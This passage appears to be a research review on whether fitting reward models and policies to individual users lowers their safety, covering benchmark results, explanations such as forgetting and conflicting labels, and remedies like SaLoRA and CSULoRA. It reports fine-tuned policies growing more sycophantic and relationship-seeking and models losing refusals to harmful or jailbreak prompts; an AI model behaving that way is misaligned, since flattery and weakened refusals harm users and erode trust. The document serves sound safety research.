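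In *Personalization Meets Safety*, a survey of risks in personalized language models, Luo, Han and colleagues (2026) warn that fine-tuning on a user's data, even harmless data, can weaken safety training. When they introduce the problem, they cite a 2023 study of fine-tuning in general and do not rely on the figure. Their warning is closer to what the appendix supports, since the pooled models lost safety without any fitting to individuals. However, the warning is about policies, and the appendix covers only reward models.

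### How reliable the comparison is

Dong and colleagues report no error bars and no repeated training runs. With 740 test pairs, chance in which pairs were selected is very unlikely to explain the 10-point loss on P-SOUPS or the 12-point gap there between the individual and pooled models. The 4-point loss and 5-point gap on PersonalLLM are less certain. Both are between two and three standard errors, by a rough calculation that treats the scores as independent. The 1-point gain on TL;DR could easily be due to chance.

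The effect of chance in training is harder to judge. Two runs on the same data can produce different models, because the order of the examples and the initial values of the LoRA matrices are random. The individual score presumably averages five to eight models per dataset, which evens out some of this variation. The pooled score seems to come from one model per dataset, so one unlucky run could shift it.

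The TL;DR results suggest that chance in training could matter. The pooled and user-conditioned models are trained in nearly the same way on that dataset, except for the ID in front of the prompt. They predict users' choices about equally well (63% and 66%), but their safety scores are 0.87 and 0.93. The ID may have helped, although it did not improve safety on the other two datasets. If the difference is due to chance, then chance can change a safety score by about 6 points. That is as much as the advantage of individual over pooled models on TL;DR and more than their advantage on PersonalLLM. The 12-point advantage on P-SOUPS would be harder to attribute to chance.

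A more serious problem is that the individual models in the safety experiment fit their users less closely than those in the main accuracy comparison did.

| Preference accuracy | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual, safety experiment | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Individual, main comparison | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Pooled, safety experiment | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Pooled, main comparison | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

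The main comparison figures are for the largest amount of training data. The pooled models are almost equally accurate in both experiments, but the individual models are less accurate in the safety experiment, by 14 points on P-SOUPS and 9 on PersonalLLM. On P-SOUPS, they are even less accurate than the main comparison's individual models trained on only 1,000 pairs (0.74). Dong and colleagues don't explain the difference. The models in the safety experiment may have been trained on fewer pairs or for fewer passes, or the finished reward model may have been harder to retrain than a plain language model.

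If fitting a user more closely reduces safety further, the measured losses are too low. On P-SOUPS, the individual models gained 15 points of accuracy and lost 10 points of safety. The models in the main comparison were 29 points more accurate than the starting model, so at the same rate they would have lost about 19 points of safety, close to the pooled model's 22. The same calculation for PersonalLLM gives a loss of about 6 points instead of 4. There is no reason to expect a constant rate, and the pooled model for P-SOUPS lost its 22 points without gaining any accuracy. Still, the advantage of individual over pooled models might shrink or disappear if the individual models learned as much about their users as they could.

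The amount of training may also have favoured the individual models. P-SOUPS has about 53,000 pairs from six users, so each individual model could learn from roughly 9,000 pairs, while the pooled model could learn from all of them. If each made one pass through its data, the pooled model took about six times as many steps and could drift further from the starting model. Dong and colleagues say that the number of steps should stay the same for different amounts of data, but they don't report how many pairs or passes they used to train the models they scored for safety. They also didn't train a control model on a mix of users' pairs the same size as one user's data, which would have settled the question.

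The accuracy comparison covers eight models, but only four have safety scores: the starting model and the pooled, user-conditioned and individual models. The other four work as follows.

- Retrieval finds the three most similar prompts in the user's past choices and puts them, with the user's preferences, in front of a language model that picks an answer. It was close to guessing on all three datasets. Because it doesn't retrain the model, fine-tuning can't have damaged its safety.
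- Variational preference learning compresses a user's choices into a hidden variable and predicts rewards from it.
- Group preference optimization trains a small additional network to predict a new user's preferences from a few examples.
- Li and colleagues' personalized reward model learns a vector for each user and one for a generic user, and trains on both at once.

The last of these is the most important omission. With the most training data, it was the most accurate method on every dataset, at 0.88 on PersonalLLM, 0.86 on P-SOUPS and 0.68 on TL;DR. Its generic user would also suit a safety test that has no users. Like the pooled model, it learns from everybody's pairs, but it also distinguishes between users, so its safety score would help show whether the pooled models lost safety because of contradictory preferences or because of the amount of training.

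### No replication so far

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with the same models or newer ones. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and later reward models may lose more or less safety when tuned to one person's preferences. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned personalized reward models on Llama 3.1 8B, which is a year newer than Llama 2, but did not test safety. Rezk and colleagues point out that personalized policies have no standard benchmark like those for general knowledge or mathematics. Researchers who want to measure how a reward model's safety loss affects the assistant would have to build much of the test themselves.

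A few later results measure safety directly but involve no reward model fitted to a user. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) studies agents personalized through memory, which store facts and past conversations and retrieve them when answering. Averaged over ten user roles, agents with memory complied with harmful requests more often than the same models without it in most categories of harm, even though nobody had planted anything malicious in the memories. The decline in safety depended on what the agent stored. It was smallest with Mem0, which keeps fairly abstract memories, and large with two systems that keep detailed records of past episodes. Since memory changes the agent's input and not its weights, the result can't confirm or refute a loss caused by fine-tuning.

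Information about the user can also improve safety scores. Luo and colleagues cite an evaluation across seven sensitive domains in which giving models this information raised scores by 43.2%. The evaluation defined safety as whether an answer suited the user's circumstances, so the same advice on medication doses could be safe for one user and dangerous for another. RewardBench can't measure this improvement because it marks the same answer as correct for everyone.

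## Why a safety score falls when the training data are about style

None of the six P-SOUPS instructions is about danger, yet the safety scores of the reward models fitted to P-SOUPS users fell by an average of 10 points. Three explanations are plausible, and more than one could be true.

The simplest explanation is forgetting. Earlier training set the model's weights so that it ranked safe answers above unsafe ones. Training on conciseness or friendliness changes those weights, and if the new data contain no dangerous requests, nothing corrects the model when its safety rankings get worse. If forgetting is the cause, the decline in safety should depend on how much the weights change rather than on what the user likes, and adding a few safety pairs to the training data should reverse it.

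Conflicting labels could also reduce safety. When one user rewards long answers and another rewards short ones, a model trained on their pooled labels can't fit both, so training keeps changing the weights without teaching the model anything. If so, pooled models should lose more safety than individual ones, especially where users disagree most.

The reward model may instead have learned a style preference that also affects how it ranks refusals. A refusal is short and leaves out what the user asked for, so a model that has learned to reward thorough answers might rank a detailed harmful answer above it. If so, the change in safety score should depend on the user. Data from someone who likes brief answers could make the model favor refusals, which would improve its rankings on harmful requests and worsen them on harmless ones.

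### Safety loss after harmless fine-tuning

The evidence for forgetting comes mostly from policies. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) first reported that fine-tuning a chat model on ordinary, harmless datasets can weaken its safety, though less than harmful data does. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues later fine-tuned models that had given almost no unsafe answers to harmful prompts. After training on only 100 harmless examples, the share of unsafe answers rose to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%.

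The type of data makes a big difference. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. They trained most of them on only 1,600 examples, using LoRA at rank 16 and a learning rate of 2e-4, which are close to Dong and colleagues' settings. They counted a model's refusals as weakened if its rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

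Training on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers, weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA versions of the seven main models, and compliance rose by a median of 22 points. Two similar datasets weakened refusals in 18 and 15 of the 21 versions. Mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact, although the mathematics problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo 2 13B.

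Chance also affected the results. When Cao and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset three times, compliance differed between the runs by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. Dong and colleagues' scores could vary similarly from run to run.

Fine-tuning may not have made these chat models "forget" which requests are harmful. For each original model, Cao and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal state as input, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe still separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

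The change appeared a few tokens later, just before the answer began. At that point, models with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the other models. The information that a request was harmful was still present, but it had less influence on the answer.

Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They cut the rate of unsafe answers by 50%, without changing the weights, by starting the answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase. They also tested whether a few unusual examples cause the damage by conflicting with safety training. Examples chosen for strong conflict, examples chosen for weak conflict and random examples all did comparable harm.

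Earlier research offers reasons why so little training is enough to lower a safety score. According to the overview in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer and relies on a small share of the weights.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to reward models, which score finished answers and never have to begin one. Something similar could happen if the small layer that turns the final internal state into a reward stopped giving weight to harmfulness. In that case, retraining only that layer on safety pairs would restore the safety score.

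The pattern of losses also differs. The chat models lost their refusals but kept most of their other abilities, whereas Dong and colleagues' individual models for P-SOUPS lost more on ordinary chat than on safety. Forgetting could still explain this if it was general, but so could learned preference, because a model fitted to someone who wants unfriendly or childish answers should rank chat answers differently from the benchmark.

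### Two users who cancel each other out

Suppose a reward model scores answers on two qualities, length and caution:

r = a · length + b · caution

The weight b is positive, which is why the model prefers refusals to harmful answers. Each training step moves the weights in proportion to

(1 − σ(d)) · (qualities of the chosen answer − qualities of the rejected answer)

where d is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected one's. If the model starts out indifferent between the answers, d is 0 and the first factor is 0.5.

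One user likes long answers and another likes short ones. They judge different pairs of answers, and each happens to choose the slightly less cautious answer.

| Choice | Difference in length | Difference in caution | Change in a | Change in b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user picks the longer answer | +1 | −0.2 | +0.5 | −0.10 |
| Second user picks the shorter answer | −1 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.05 |
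| Total | | | 0 | −0.15 |

The two choices cancel out on length, the only quality either user cares about, but they accidentally lower the weight on caution. The next two pairs might raise it again, but when a model already ranks 92% of safety pairs correctly, random changes can lower that score more than they can raise it.

Accidental changes also occur when the model trains on one consistent user, but they shrink as training continues. Once the model gives that user's preferred answers a lead of 3, the first factor drops from 0.5 to about 0.05, so each step is a tenth of its original size. When the model trains on two users with opposite preferences, it can never predict the choices, so the factor stays around 0.5 however long training lasts.

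Jang and colleagues describe writing the P-SOUPS candidates separately for each instruction, so users with opposing preferences probably judged different answers. If they had judged the same pair, the accidental changes would have cancelled out as well.

Pooling has a more general effect, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove mathematically. With unlimited data, a pooled reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen user prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative:

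BC(y) = average over alternatives z of P(y preferred to z)

If two users have exactly opposite tastes, an answer that beats 80% of the alternatives for one beats 20% for the other. Averaged over both users, every answer has a Borda count of 50%. A pooled model trained on such users has no basis for ranking answers, which matches the 49% accuracy that Dong and colleagues found on P-SOUPS.

Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel. If most users slightly prefer a harmful answer because it is more informative, and a few strongly object to it, the harmful answer can still rank higher. This could affect safety even when users' preferences aren't exact opposites.

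Dong and colleagues' results fit this explanation for pooled models. The pooled model trained on P-SOUPS learned nothing about its users, but its safety score fell by 22 points and its score for ordinary chat fell from 0.96 to 0.65. This suggests that contradictory training data do more damage than consistent data from one person, although the pooled model may also have trained for longer.

Conflict between users can't explain why the individual models lost safety, because each was trained on data from only one P-SOUPS user. At most, it accounts for the 12 points by which the pooled model did worse.

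### Judging helpfulness and judging harmlessness

Siththaranjan and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows how far a reward model's safety depends on what its raters were told to judge. They used a public Anthropic dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful and honest of two answers and others chose the less harmful one. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness labels, one on the harmlessness labels and one on both.

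In the original data, the type of prompt usually indicated whether raters had been told to judge helpfulness or harmlessness. Most prompts in the helpfulness set were harmless, while most in the harmlessness set had been written to provoke bad behaviour. A model trained on both sets could therefore apply each standard to its own type of prompt and avoid the conflict between them. To remove this clue, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 applied the same standard as the human raters, it agreed with them 63% of the time.

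The safety test used 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a chatbot's safety training. Each pair had one safe answer and one unsafe one.

| Training labels | Unsafe answer ranked higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, merged | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Forgetting did not cause these differences, because all three models started from the plain Llama 2 7B language model, which had not been trained as a reward model and so had no safety ranking to forget. They also trained for roughly the same number of steps. Changing what the raters judged was therefore enough to raise the error rate from 3.7% to 52.4%.

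This only partly supports the idea that a learned preference can make a reward model unsafe. A rate of 52.4% on 187 pairs is indistinguishable from guessing, so the helpfulness model showed little preference between safe and unsafe answers. A strong preference for compliance would have pushed the rate well above 50%.

After the relabelling, the helpfulness data presumably also included many harmful prompts, so the model could learn directly that raters preferred a harmful answer to a refusal. A model fitted to a P-SOUPS user would have to generalize from harmless prompts if that user's pairs contained no harmful requests.

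Merging the labels gave an error rate close to 28%, the midpoint of the other two. For someone who judges only helpfulness, pooling with people who judge harmlessness would therefore improve safety. Dong and colleagues instead found pooled models less safe than individual ones. But pooling can add a concern for safety only if some of the users have one, and none of the P-SOUPS users had been told to judge harmlessness.

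Siththaranjan and colleagues partly undid the effect of merging, without new labels, by training models to predict a range of possible rewards for each answer instead of one number. Answers that raters disagreed about tended to get a wide range, so ranking answers by the low end of their range penalized the disputed ones. In one version, this cut the rate of unsafe rankings from 32.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. The merged data still contained usable information about safety, which a single average reward had hidden.

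### The TL;DR result

Individual models lost no safety on TL;DR, and each explanation has to account for that.

The TL;DR result seems to count against forgetting, since these models were fine-tuned too. But TL;DR has only one task, summarizing posts, and Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a single task mostly left refusals intact. Neither of their single-task datasets was about summarization, so the comparison is loose. The weights may also have changed less on TL;DR than on the other datasets. Measuring that change would be the most direct check, but Dong and colleagues don't report it.

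The result fits less well with the idea that noisy training is harmful in itself. The individual models predicted only 65% of their annotators' choices. If a model always assigns a probability of 0.65 to the answer it favours, and the annotator picks that answer 65% of the time, the average size of the first factor in the example above is 0.65 × 0.35 + 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.46. That is almost as large as the 0.5 produced by two opposed users, yet safety held up.

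One possible reason is that two summaries of the same Reddit post rarely differ in how cautious they are, so the accidental changes had little to do with safety. The same amount of noise could lower safety more on P-SOUPS, where the answers cover many kinds of instructions. The pooled model's 5-point loss on TL;DR is weak evidence for conflict between users, because the user-conditioned model was trained on the same pairs and its score did not fall.

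Learned preference fits TL;DR easily, but the result hardly tests it, because the individual models had learned no new preference to extend to refusals.

The TL;DR results show that fitting a reward model to a person's preferences doesn't always lower its safety score. Conflicting labels are still the best explanation for the extra drop in pooled models' safety scores on P-SOUPS. The individual models' drops on the two simulated datasets could come from forgetting or from learned preferences, and the averages published by Dong and colleagues aren't enough to tell which.

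### Remedies as evidence

If forgetting is the cause, protecting the weights that matter for safety should prevent the loss, and a little safety training should reverse it. Both have worked in chat models. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with a few safety examples, which suggests that fine-tuning had not erased what the models needed in order to refuse.

Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, protect safety during training. They run about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers through the model and record the output of each layer they plan to adapt. They then find the 32 directions in which most of that output lies. Ordinary LoRA adds the correction B · A to a layer's weights. SaLoRA adds

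C · B · A, where C = I − U · Uᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix and the columns of U are the 32 directions. Multiplying by C removes the part of the correction's output that lies along them, so fine-tuning can change the layer's output only in other directions. SaLoRA also starts A and B at values that suit the new task, because the restriction otherwise makes training harder.

CSULoRA instead repairs a LoRA correction after training. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, subtract the weights of a model before its alignment training from its weights afterwards, and treat the main directions of the difference as safety-related. They split the finished correction into four parts, according to whether its inputs and outputs lie along those directions. The part that fits on both sides stays as it is. Each of the other parts shrinks by a factor of

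1 / (1 + λ), where λ = E / E₀

E is the size of the part being shrunk, measured as the sum of its squared entries. E₀ is the size of the part that stays, plus 5% of the size of the whole correction. A part much smaller than E₀ hardly changes, one equal to E₀ shrinks by half, and one three times as large as E₀ shrinks to a quarter.

The table gives the share of harmful prompts that produced an unsafe answer. In the SaLoRA experiments, Llama Guard 3 classified answers as safe or unsafe. In the CSULoRA experiments, any answer without a recognizable refusal phrase counted as unsafe, so rates from the two sets aren't directly comparable.

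| Training data | Chat model | Before | LoRA | SaLoRA | CSULoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 23.7% | 3.5% | – |
| Harmless | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | – |
| Harmless | Mistral 7B | 47.8% | 82.5% | 31.7% | – |
| 5% unsafe | Llama 3.2 3B | 2.7% | 60.6% | 40.6% | 1.7% |
| 5% unsafe | Gemma 3 4B | 2.5% | 48.9% | 54.6% | 1.4% |

SaLoRA prevented most of the safety loss from fine-tuning on harmless data, as expected if forgetting causes that loss. The Mistral model became safer than it was before fine-tuning, so the method may do more than preserve existing safety.

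Marchenko Breneur and colleagues had found the effect of harmless data "inconsistent across datasets and hyperparameters", so they chose a harder test and mixed 1,000 unsafe examples into 19,000 harmless ones. This taught the models to comply with harmful requests. SaLoRA helped only partly on one model and not at all on the other, as would be expected if it prevents accidental damage but can't stop a model from learning unsafe behavior. However, the team built SaLoRA's protection from only 64 safety examples and trained for three passes instead of one, which may also have weakened it.

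CSULoRA restored safety even in models that had learned to comply from examples, so a successful repair wouldn't prove that a reward model had merely forgotten its safety training. If the repaired model still predicted its user as well as before, the safety loss was probably a side effect. If accuracy fell as safety recovered, the loss was probably linked to the user's preference. In the CSULoRA experiments, the score for following instructions, the skill that the harmless examples taught, fell from 83.0% to 79.2% on the Llama model and rose from 84.4% to 85.8% on Gemma.

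The studies tested these remedies only on chat models, not on individual reward models. SaLoRA would be fairly easy to adapt, since Dong and colleagues already used LoRA. CSULoRA would be harder, because the difference between a plain language model and a finished reward model includes everything the reward model learned about judging answers. The directions CSULoRA protected would therefore not be specific to safety.

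In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest two remedies for personalized reward models. One is to add a safety constraint to the training that all users share. The other is to combine each user's reward model with a shared safety model that filters or restricts unsafe answers. They tested neither, and their method enforces no safety constraint. A shared safety model is attractive in practice because it could protect users whatever caused the decline in safety, but for the same reason it would not help identify the cause.

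The method of Cai and colleagues could also help show whether a fall in the safety score comes from forgetting or from the user's preferences. It gives each user a weighted sum of two base reward functions, and fitting it to a new user changes only the weights. The base functions stay the same, so fitting can't erase what they learned, and any fall in the safety score at that step would come from the user's preferences. Cai and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted users' choices, so this comparison has yet to be made.

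## Language models fitted to individuals

Developers can also personalize a policy by training it directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such a policy on the people whose choices it had learned from. The policy refused about as often as the starting model, but the experiment did not measure toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. Nobody appears to have trained a policy on one real person's preferences and then counted how many harmful prompts it refuses.

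### How P-DPO learns about a user

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the policy's own probabilities as a reward. If π is the policy in training and π₀ is the starting model, the reward for an answer is

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

In DPO, an answer has a high reward if training has made it more likely than it was under the starting model. The method puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss, so training raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. The constant β controls how close the policy stays to the starting model.

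Li and colleagues developed a personalized version, P-DPO, which works as follows.

1. Each user gets an embedding, a block of learned numbers that takes up the space of ten tokens. A generic user, who stands for anyone the policy hasn't met, gets one too.
2. The embedding goes in front of the prompt. The policy processes it like text, although it corresponds to no actual words.
3. For each preference pair, the policy computes the DPO loss once with the embedding of the user who made the choice and once with the generic embedding.
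4. Training adjusts the embeddings and the policy's weights together to reduce

α · (loss for the named user) + (1 − α) · (loss for the generic user)

Suppose β is 0.5 and a user preferred a short answer to a long one. With that user's embedding, the short answer is four times as likely as it was at the start and the long one half as likely. The difference in reward is 0.5 · log(8), or 1.04, which gives a loss of 0.30. With the generic embedding, the short answer is only 1.5 times as likely as it was at the start and the long one is unchanged, so the loss is 0.60. If α is 0.5, the combined loss is 0.45.

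The policy would learn nothing about how to treat strangers at α = 1 and nothing about individuals at α = 0. Li et al. and Kirk et al. both used α = 0.5.

P-DPO trains one policy for everyone. All users share the same model weights and only the embedding differs, so P-DPO most closely resembles a user-conditioned reward model. In the version that Kirk and colleagues used, the policy learns ten shared blocks of numbers and each user's embedding is a weighted sum of them, so users differ only in the ten weights in that sum. If training on everyone's choices weakens the policy's refusals, it could weaken them for all users at once.

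The generic-user loss uses the same preference pairs as the named-user loss, which limits its value as a safeguard. Li and colleagues suggest that the shared part of the embeddings can capture what users have in common on matters such as factuality and safety, but it can do so only if the pairs include choices about those matters.

### Conversations with 530 returning participants

The training data came from PRISM, an earlier project in which 1,500 people in 75 countries talked to language models and rated their answers. About two years later, Kirk and colleagues invited the participants back, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each of them talked to four models without knowing which was which:

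- the starting model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct
- a pooled policy, made by training the starting model with ordinary DPO on all PRISM users' choices
- an individually fitted policy, made with P-DPO and run with the participant's own embedding
- a prompted model, which was Llama with 8 or 70 billion parameters and a written description of the participant

Participants held conversations on four themes: anything they liked, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. For each theme, they wrote an opening message, chose the best of the four answers, and then talked to all four models for at least two minutes. Afterwards they ranked the models, rated them from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription.

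| Model | Chosen after the first answer | Rating relative to the starting model | Weekly payment relative to the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individually fitted | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Starting model | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Most of the improvement came from training on people's preferences in general. Fitting to the individual added only 1.46 points out of 100, and the final rankings showed no clear difference between the two fine-tuned policies. When participants ranked one of those two first, it was the individually fitted one 53% of the time.

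Li and colleagues had reported a larger advantage on PRISM, where GPT-4o simulated each user and preferred P-DPO's answers to ordinary DPO's in 62% to 66% of 76 comparisons. The two tests aren't equivalent, because Li and colleagues counted ties as wins and gave both policies a written profile of the user. Still, individual fitting looked more valuable with simulated users than participants later found it.

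Length explains part of the preference for fine-tuned policies, which wrote longer answers. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the individually fitted policy's lead over the starting model fell from 5.78 points to 3.26, and the pooled policy's lead fell from 4.33 to 2.54. The adjusted difference between the two policies is about 0.7 points.

One likely reason for the small gap is that the policy had little data from each person. PRISM contains about 46 ratings per person, whereas each P-SOUPS user in the experiment by Dong and colleagues had roughly 9,000 preference pairs. The pooled policy may also personalize somewhat without knowing who the user is. If people who ask about religion tend to like a certain kind of answer, the policy can learn to answer questions about religion that way. Changes in taste are a less likely explanation, because 92% of participants agreed that their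 earlier description of ideal AI behaviour still represented their preferences.

The small gap also limits what the experiment can show about safety. If individual fitting barely changed how much people liked the answers, it was unlikely to change how safe they were. Dong and colleagues' result for the TL;DR annotators has the same limitation.

### Sycophancy, relationship-seeking and refusals

Kirk and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.4, grade the conversations on several traits on a scale from 1 to 10. The two fine-tuned policies scored 0.50 points higher on sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) and 0.63 points higher on relationship-seeking, which includes acting as a friend and claiming shared experiences. They were also more specific (+0.46) and slightly less opinionated (−0.11).

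These figures compare the fine-tuned policies with the starting and prompted models combined. The prompted model had the lowest scores for sycophancy and relationship-seeking, so the increases relative to the starting model alone must be smaller than 0.50 and 0.63.

Participants tended to give higher ratings for sycophancy and relationship-seeking. Each additional point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher, and each additional point of relationship-seeking with a rating 1.11 points higher, holding length and the other traits constant. Training on such ratings could therefore make later policies even more sycophantic.

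The individually fitted policy had the highest average scores on both traits, 3.09 for sycophancy and 3.60 for relationship-seeking. Kirk and colleagues don't report a direct test of its overall difference from the pooled policy, but their appendix compares the two turn by turn in conversations with at least three user messages, accounting for how the user and the policy had been behaving. At each turn, the individually fitted policy was 0.08 points more sycophantic than the pooled one (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.14). About 39% of a policy's score carried over from one turn to the next, so the gap would level off at around 0.13 points. For relationship-seeking, the difference was 0.03 points and could easily be due to chance.

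Individual fitting therefore seems to add a little sycophancy, but most of the increase comes from preference training of any kind. Similarly, pooled training accounted for the safety loss in Dong and colleagues' reward models.

Neither trait is a measure of harmlessness. A sycophantic assistant might praise a user's business plan and still refuse to explain how to make a weapon, while a blunt one might explain it. Sycophancy can also cause harm, for example by encouraging a bad decision, and Kirk and colleagues warn that relationship-seeking may lead to emotional dependence. But a rise in either score doesn't show whether a safety score like RewardBench's has fallen.

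The graders scored refusals on a scale of full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal, and the scores did not differ detectably among the four models (p = 0.39). This is the most direct evidence on refusals from a policy fitted to real people, and it shows no decline. But Kirk and colleagues did not separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and none of the four themes called for dangerous requests. Hardly anyone made such requests, so the study could have missed a policy that had become more likely to help with a crime.

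Kirk and colleagues also trained fairly lightly, making one pass through the data with rank-8 LoRA and a learning rate one sixth of Dong and colleagues'. DPO also discourages the policy from moving far from the starting model, while the reward models were trained without this constraint. More intensive training might have affected refusals more.

### How well simulated people predict real ones

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants. For each participant, GPT-4o received their demographic details and the descriptions of their values and preferred AI behaviour that they had written for PRISM. In one version, it read the participant's four conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking the models.

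| Who ranked the models | Same top choice as the participant | Rank agreement (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Participant, using their own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o, after reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| Random guessing | 25% | 0 |

The top row measures self-consistency. Kirk and colleagues turned each participant's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the same person gave directly. GPT-4o closed about a third of the gap between guessing and this self-consistency level when it read the real conversations, and about a sixth when it held its own conversations.

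Ignoring ties, the self-consistency figure (a τ of 0.57) means that a participant's ratings and rankings agreed on about 79% of pairs of models. Dong and colleagues assumed that people are at most about 90% consistent. The participants were judging whole conversations, often with similar models, so the 79% figure may not apply to pairs of single answers. If it did, there would be less room for personalization than Dong and colleagues assumed.

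GPT-4o was much better at predicting averages. Its estimates of the four models' popularity across all participants correlated at 0.98 or higher with the human results, although with only four data points. When given the real conversations, GPT-4o still ranked the pooled policy above the individually fitted one, reversing the human ranking on the comparison that matters most for personalization.

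Some of GPT-4o's errors came from the order in which the models appeared, which was random. After holding its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the model in the first position best 44.9% of the time and the one in the last position best 7.2% of the time. For human participants, the figures were 24.1% and 28.6%.

These results don't invalidate the safety scores that Dong and colleagues measured for simulated users. Those simulated users were not designed to imitate particular people, and RewardBench tests a reward model the same way regardless of who supplied the preferences. But the results do raise doubt about whether a reward model fitted to a real person would lose as much safety. Simulated people could probably help compare training methods on average, but they are a poor guide to which individuals would end up with a less safe model.

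The problem is worse when simulated people also write the prompts. GPT-4o's prompts tended to cover familiar policy questions such as universal basic income, while subjects such as abortion and immigration to Britain came up only in conversations with humans. Kirk and colleagues attribute this partly to GPT-4o's safety training. A safety test built on such simulated conversations could miss the requests on which the tested model might fail.

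In longer conversations, the policy tended to become more sycophantic in response to a human who was becoming more sycophantic, but it became less sycophantic when GPT-4o played the user. A study that used simulated people to examine how an assistant comes to validate a harmful belief could therefore find an effect in the wrong direction.

### Accurate reward models and the answers they guide

Policies can also follow an individual's preferences without any change to their weights, if a personalized reward model guides them as they write. Rezk and colleagues tested whether a more accurate reward model leads to better answers in this setting. At each step, the policy considers its most likely next tokens and picks the one with the highest value of

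log π(token) + λ · r(token)

where π is the policy's probability, r is the personalized reward and λ sets the strength of the guidance. Adding these values over a whole answer gives a score for the answer. Policy accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, and it correlated only weakly with the reward model's own accuracy.

The results below are for a version of TL;DR with simple style preferences and a policy of 1.7 billion parameters.

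| Reward model | Its own accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRE (a mix of shared reward functions for each user) | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| MPU (a small separate network for each user) | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| Pooled | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| None | – | 64.6% |

MPU is the closest of these to an individual reward model. It predicted users' choices better than the pooled model, but the policy it guided recognized their preferences less often than an unguided policy.

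Rezk and colleagues then had policies write titles for researchers' abstracts and scored them by word overlap with the researchers' own titles. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the pooled reward model was 85.0% accurate, and the titles it guided scored 45.96 out of 100. LoRE was 65.6% accurate and scored 45.97. A variant of LoRE matched the pooled model's accuracy but scored only 41.07, below the unguided policy's 45.46. Putting relevant examples of the user's preferences in the prompt worked best, scoring 48.90.

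P-DPO showed a similar gap between recognizing preferences and writing to match them. Its policy accuracy was 77.6%, but its titles scored only 40.65. Rezk and colleagues list the same P-DPO results for every model size, so they probably trained only one version. If they used the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, P-DPO improved on the untrained policy by only 0.33 points.

These tests are narrow, and word overlap is a crude way to judge a title. Still, if a 20-point difference in accuracy can leave the text almost unchanged, a 10-point fall in a safety score might also have little effect on what users read. An unchanged safety score would not guarantee equally safe text either, since equally accurate reward models produced titles of different quality.

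Using a reward model to guide a policy while it generates an answer creates a further safety problem. RewardBench tests reward models on complete answers, but the first few tokens usually determine whether a policy refuses. A reward model trained on complete answers has to score those tokens before the rest of the answer exists. It could rank every complete refusal correctly and still steer the policy towards compliance at the start.

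A direct test would give harmful prompts to the same policy, guided in turn by a starting, a pooled and an individual reward model, and count the refusals under each. The reward model that guided the answers shouldn't also grade them. When Rezk and colleagues used the pooled reward model to compare titles it had guided with unguided ones, it rated the guided titles higher 99.9% of the time, although they were barely closer to what users had written.

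### Policies fitted to one character

The closest measurement of refusals comes from role-play. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 95 copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct, each on dialogue for a different character. The original model refused 98.5% of the 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench, all but about 8. The character models refused 74.8% on average, all but about 131.

In a second experiment with ten characters, Zhao and colleagues trained three starting models. The table gives the average refusal rate on three sets of harmful prompts.

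| Starting model | Before training | After ordinary training | After training with SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
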